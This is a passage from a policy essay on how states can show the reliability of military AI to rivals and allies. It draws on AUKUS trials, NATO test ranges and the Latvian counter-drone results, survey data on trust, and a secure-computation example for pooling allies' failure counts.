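Even if China believes the safeguards are real, it may wonder why the navy won't discuss performance. Suppose 60% of navies with good AI and 90% of navies with bad AI would keep their hit rates secret. If China initially thought good and bad AI equally likely, the navy's silence should lower its estimate of the chance that the AI is good from 50% to 40%. The navy would have reassured China somewhat but lost some deterrence. It could avoid much of this loss by keeping the hit rates of all its weapons secret as a standing rule, so that China could infer little from its silence about any one of them.

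Some militaries won't want to show that their AI is reliable. Brundage points out that they may prefer rivals to fear it, or may be unwilling to give up the flexibility to use it as they choose. Showing reliability conflicts least with the aims of a state that mainly wants to defend territory. If its boats can fire only in its own waters, it can demonstrate both the restriction and their accuracy, because an accurate boat that can't fire elsewhere threatens an invader much more than a neighbour that stays away. The restriction would severely limit a navy whose war plans depend on attacking first, so a rival that could verify the restriction would have some evidence that the navy has no such plans.

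## Why allies are an easier audience, and where they still doubt

A country that relies on a partner's weapons for its defence has little reason to hope they fail. The Philippines is a treaty ally of the United States, so it would want American drone boats off Luzon to find and hit an invasion fleet, whereas China might gain if they missed. The Philippines is also much less likely than China to use a test report to plan an attack. The United States can therefore show an ally more, including failure rates and demonstrations of the boats. But an ally operates close to these weapons, so it might suffer from their mistakes before any rival did.

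### The risks of a partner's machine

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, according to Reuters' *Kuwait shoots down US jets in friendly fire incident* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would have had a pilot aboard. The incident therefore shows how badly human crews can misidentify their partners, and is not evidence against AI. An AI system would have to make fewer such mistakes than human crews do.

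Friendly fire is also one of the easier errors for allies to measure, because they can test for it with their own aircraft rather than an enemy's. They can fly past a partner's air-defence system, with its weapons disconnected, and count how often the software labels them hostile. At 500 independent flights a day, two months without an error would show with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, by the rule of three. A wartime coalition flying 2,000 sorties a day could still see a wrong label every five days at that rate, so it would need a second check before anyone fired. Damaged aircraft that had stopped broadcasting their identity would raise the true rate.

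An ally could also end up in a war because of another country's software. If an American boat sailing from a Philippine port fired on a Chinese destroyer by mistake, China might strike the port, even though no Philippine official had approved the software.

Legal liability also gives allies a reason to be wary of seeing test evidence. International law can hold a state responsible for knowingly helping another state commit a wrongful act. An ally that supplied images for a strike like the one on the school in Minab could more easily deny knowing of a fault in the targeting system if it had not read a test report describing it. Some governments may therefore prefer not to see the evidence, or may want a right to withdraw their data after seeing it.

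A country that buys AI software may have no right to inspect the model. It can test the version it receives, but the supplier may later send an update that changes how the software behaves. A published hash of the version that passed testing would at least let the buyer confirm that its copy is the same.

### Testing on an ally's range

Governments already have legal arrangements for sharing tests. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) describes international test and evaluation agreements, which let one country pay per test to use another's facilities. The partners can also run joint trials, exchange data and post staff to each other's sites. In 2021 the United States had such bilateral agreements with 11 countries and also belonged to a programme with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

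Norway was one of the 11. If its navy wanted to know whether an American boat could recognise fishing vessels in a snowy fjord, it could invite the Americans to a Norwegian range and choose vessels the developers had never seen. Stanley-Lockman argues that predictable performance in an unfamiliar test environment shows allies that a system isn't suited only to American tests.

Mutual recognition is cheaper because one country accepts another's result and skips its own test, but it also accepts any faults the first test missed. If each country's test has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault, and the two tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is only 4%. Under mutual recognition only one test is run, so the chance stays at 20%.

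The Pentagon sometimes buys allies' equipment after testing it. Stanley-Lockman counts 280 testing projects that led to purchases over 40 years. This is good evidence that tests can persuade a sceptical military to buy foreign equipment, though few of those projects can have involved modern AI.

In 2021 the agreements did not cover India, Japan or South Korea. Japan and South Korea are US treaty allies that could be close to any war with China. Even countries with agreements may hesitate to share test data that reveals their systems' vulnerabilities.

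### What AUKUS has shown

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, held its first AI trial at Upavon in England on 28 April 2023. Breaking Defense reports that teams from the three countries developed machine-learning models together and tested them. The trial tested how well the AI identified targets, using drones, British tanks and armoured vehicles, a hired self-propelled gun and an infantry vehicle of Eastern Bloc origin. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) called it the first time AI developed jointly by the three countries had run on their autonomous systems during a reconnaissance mission.

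In later trials, the partners concentrated on operating each other's equipment. In 2025, people in Australia remotely operated an extra-large uncrewed submarine in the United Kingdom, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes as they look ahead* (2026). With Japan, the partners also tested a secure link for launching a drone from thousands of kilometres away. These trials are evidence that the communications worked and that the partners were willing to hand over control, but not that the software makes good decisions.

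The Maritime Big Play exercise, which began in late 2025, involved more than 200 people and about 30 systems. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reports that an Australian attack drone struck a target at range, but gives no failure rates. A single hit doesn't rule out that the drone misses nine times in ten. Participants presumably saw the misses too, so the partners know far more than the public does.

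The Royal Navy says the three countries planned in 2026 to develop a shared test environment that simulates real operations. This could build more trust than another demonstration, because each country could run the same scenarios on its partners' systems. They would still have to agree on how realistic the simulation was.

### NATO's principles and its test ranges

Reliability is one of NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under it, each AI application should have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and NATO expects testing within those uses throughout the system's life. Testing can best support narrow claims of this kind.

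A Data and AI Review Board, with a nominee from each member state, is supposed to turn the principles into practice. It began work on a certification standard in February 2023, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026). But NATO describes this as a process standard, which would certify how a team develops its system, not how often the system fails. NATO's own project leaders assess themselves, and member states don't have to use the board's tools. An ally would learn roughly the same from this as from a rival's published procedures.

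NATO's test ranges could provide stronger evidence. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) set up the ranges and a scheme of "Innovation Badges" for products that pass trials. It also encouraged members to voluntarily recognise each other's certification standards. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* explains that a badge for an anti-drone system will show its score from one to ten in each of several situations, such as defending a convoy. When one of the six ranges runs a test, observers from the other five attend, so that a score should mean the same in Latvia as in Italy.

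A badge applies to the configuration the range tested. A significant update reduces its validity, while a minor one may be acceptable, and NATO was still negotiating with its members over which updates count as significant. This is difficult to decide for AI, because a small change to a model's weights can alter its behaviour in unintended ways. NATO expected to start a pilot in September 2026.

Members can already buy through a related scheme. On 5 November 2026, NATO opened a marketplace for anti-drone systems (NATO, 2026). *Procurement in one day* (Cazalet, 2026) reports that it began with 16 systems from five companies. Buyers can choose systems that have passed tests for specific tasks, such as protecting a convoy up to 300 metres long moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour, or guarding a 20-kilometre stretch of border. The official announcements did not name the 16 systems, which makes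 it harder for Russia to prepare against them but also prevents outsiders from checking how well they work. Many of these products probably combine some automated software with ordinary radars and jammers, so a pass is evidence about the whole system rather than the software alone.

### When most of the systems fail

The most informative result from the ranges comes from the first round of testing in Latvia, where, according to UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*, more than 90% of electronic warfare systems failed. Many companies had designed their products to stop commercial drones, but the Latvian range used heavily modified battlefield drones that switched between unusual frequencies.

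Some companies then stayed away from the second round because they feared for their reputations. Modris Kairišs, the Latvian officer who runs the centre, said they had misunderstood its purpose, which was to improve products, not sell them. But their withdrawal makes later results harder to interpret. Suppose 100 systems enter the first round and ten pass. If 60 of the failures don't return, the pass rate in the second round rises from 10% to 25%, even if no system has improved. A buyer would need to know who withdrew and how many attempts each successful company had made.

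The failures still support the case for allied testing. Without the tests, the companies might have kept selling these systems based on their own demonstrations, and the first customers might have discovered the faults under attack. A successful test may not stay relevant for long, though. An officer quoted in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses mark Europe’s counter-drone* (Ruitenberg, 2026) said drone technology was "a couple of steps ahead" of countermeasures.

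### Lin-Greenberg's warning, six years later

Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI would make it harder for allies to fight and make decisions together. Countries without AI might contribute less, as did the many NATO members with few precision-guided weapons over Kosovo in 1999. Training AI would also require allies to exchange raw data, which reveals much more about a country's sensors than a finished intelligence report does. And a rival could corrupt the data of the ally with the weakest security and mislead everyone who used it.

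He argues that AI leaves allies less time to consult on decisions, and that leaders who trust it to different degrees may disagree about whether to act on its warning. A rival could widen the disagreement with forged recordings of allied leaders.

The closest allies have done better on data than this might suggest. The AUKUS countries were building joint models three years after the article appeared. But they are the easiest case, since all three share intelligence under an arrangement that dates from 1946 and that Lin-Greenberg offered as a model. Their success is a poor guide to whether Turkey and Greece would pool images of the Aegean.

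The divide between countries with and without AI looks less rigid than he feared, at least for drones. Latvia, one of NATO's smaller members, hosts the alliance's busiest test range. This fits another of his predictions, that a small country with the right expertise could gain influence, as Estonia did in cyber defence.

He seems to have been right about speed. If AI suggests 1,000 targets in a day, as Maven reportedly did at the start of the war with Iran, a large alliance can't debate each one. He proposes that governments agree in advance on what commanders may do. NATO did something similar in the 1970s. When faster Soviet preparations cut its expected time for deliberation from a week to four days, it gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures. Doing the same for AI would make early evidence of reliability much more important, because governments that had delegated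 the decision couldn't ask for a test report once a crisis began.

### How far allied publics and officers trust AI

Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which trust in AI varied widely among American allies. Another survey he cites asked about lethal autonomous weapons.

| Country | Trust AI | Oppose lethal autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13% | – |
| South Korea | 17% | 74% |
| Canada | 21% | – |
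| United States | 25% | 52% |
| Spain | 34% | – |
| Poland | 40% | – |
| Turkey | 43% | – |
| Germany | – | 72% |

These figures are old, and the first column concerns AI in general, so they are poor evidence of what people now think about any particular weapon. The opposition in Germany and South Korea could still matter, because both countries host large American forces and could refuse to let them use such weapons from their territory.

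Proof of reliability would address only some of this opposition. People may doubt that the weapons work, or they may object to a machine deciding to kill at all. If half of the German opponents objected on principle, even perfect test results would leave 36% of the public opposed.

Officials may react differently from the public. In the British experiments on automated nuclear threats, members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but Members of Parliament did not. Military officers might differ from both groups. In 2019 the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command said he was not yet willing to rely on AI to analyse drone video. One general's view does not show what officers in general think, and Lin-Greenberg left it to future research whether officers in some countries trust AI more than those in others.

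In a useful experiment, researchers would give officers from several allied countries the same test record for a warning system. They would tell half the officers that their own military had run the tests and the other half that a partner's military had. If the second group were much less willing to act on the results, mutual recognition of test results would save money in peacetime but might fail in a crisis.

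### What allies keep from each other

Even close allies worry about where their secrets will go. The United States held back intelligence from South Vietnam partly because it feared that communist sympathisers would pass it on. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each ally had a 2% yearly chance of leaking a test report, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 4% if the United States shared it with its two AUKUS partners and about 47% if it shared it with all 31 of its NATO allies. The United States might reasonably give Britain a list of failure categories and give the whole alliance only a score.

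Companies also have secrets to protect. According to Stanley-Lockman, the contractor holds the rights to the data under most American defence contracts, so a government may be unable to share test data with an ally even when it wants to. American export rules can require a licence before a company shows a foreign government technical details of a weapon, although the United States relaxed these rules for Australia and Britain in 2024.

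Cryptography may help allies more easily than rivals. Lin-Greenberg suggests identifying targets from pooled intelligence with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without revealing their own data. Allies could also use it to pool failure counts. Suppose three navies use the same software and have recorded four, seven and two failures. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each partner.

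| | Share held by the US | Share held by the UK | Share held by Australia | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 10 | −9 | 3 | 4 |
| UK | −2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Australia | 6 | 1 | −5 | 2 |
| Published sum | 14 | −3 | 2 | 13 |

Each navy adds up the shares it holds and publishes only the sum. The three sums give the total, 13, and no navy learns another's count unless two of them pool what they know. A real system would use much larger random numbers. It still couldn't stop a navy from entering a false count, but allies that depend on the same software have less reason to lie than rivals do.

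Allies have more reason to exaggerate how well their systems work when one is selling to another. A government that wants to export its drones will prefer to demonstrate them in good weather. A protector may also exaggerate to keep a nervous ally calm. The inflated claims about Patriot missiles in 1991 may have helped to calm Israel in this way. Buyers can protect themselves by choosing the test conditions, but a small country that depends on the seller for its defence may not feel able to insist on this.

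Some militaries begin with work they can show openly. The Pentagon has run public competitions for AI that assesses disaster damage in satellite images, and the philosopher David Danks told Undark's *The Military’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* that such work helps people abroad "respect us and listen to us and trust us". A 2019 American agreement with Singapore also focused on disaster relief. Through such projects, partners can learn how carefully each other tests AI without either exposing a weapon. They learn much less about how the AI would perform in war, where enemies try to hide from it.

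### Whether a rival should believe an ally

China can't attend a test at a NATO range, but it can listen to the allies that do. Those allies have seen evidence that China hasn't, but they want China to believe that American weapons work. Suppose an ally would publicly praise 95% of good systems and 70% of bad ones. If China initially thought a system equally likely to be good or bad, the ally's praise should raise its confidence that the system is good to only about 58%.

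Endorsements from more allies wouldn't necessarily help. If China treated five such endorsements as independent, its confidence would rise to about 82%. But if all five allies had watched the same trial, the last four endorsements would add almost nothing.

An ally's behaviour can be better evidence than its praise. If Australia regularly sent crewed frigates to sea among armed American drone boats, a serious fault could kill Australian sailors. China could see the ships and infer that officers with access to the test results considered the risk acceptable. This resembles Frank Kendall's flight in the AI-controlled fighter and has a similar limit, because Australia's confidence that the boats won't fire on its own frigates doesn't show that they won't fire by mistake on Chinese ones.

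An ally's praise is also more credible if that ally sometimes criticises its partners' systems. Latvia embarrassed companies from friendly countries by disclosing that most electronic warfare systems had failed, so a later report from the same range that a system had passed would deserve more weight. If an ally would praise every good system but only 20% of bad ones, its praise should raise China's confidence that a system is good from 50% to about 83%.

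China might be most persuaded by a confidential report that the United States had written for its allies and Chinese spies had stolen. The United States would risk a serious breach with its allies if it misled them about software that their forces depend on, so such a report is probably more honest than a press release. But American officials know that allies leak, and could write the report with Chinese readers in mind. The Pentagon also once failed to tell Congress that it had made a missile-defence target easier to detect, so Chinese analysts couldn't assume that it had told its allies everything.
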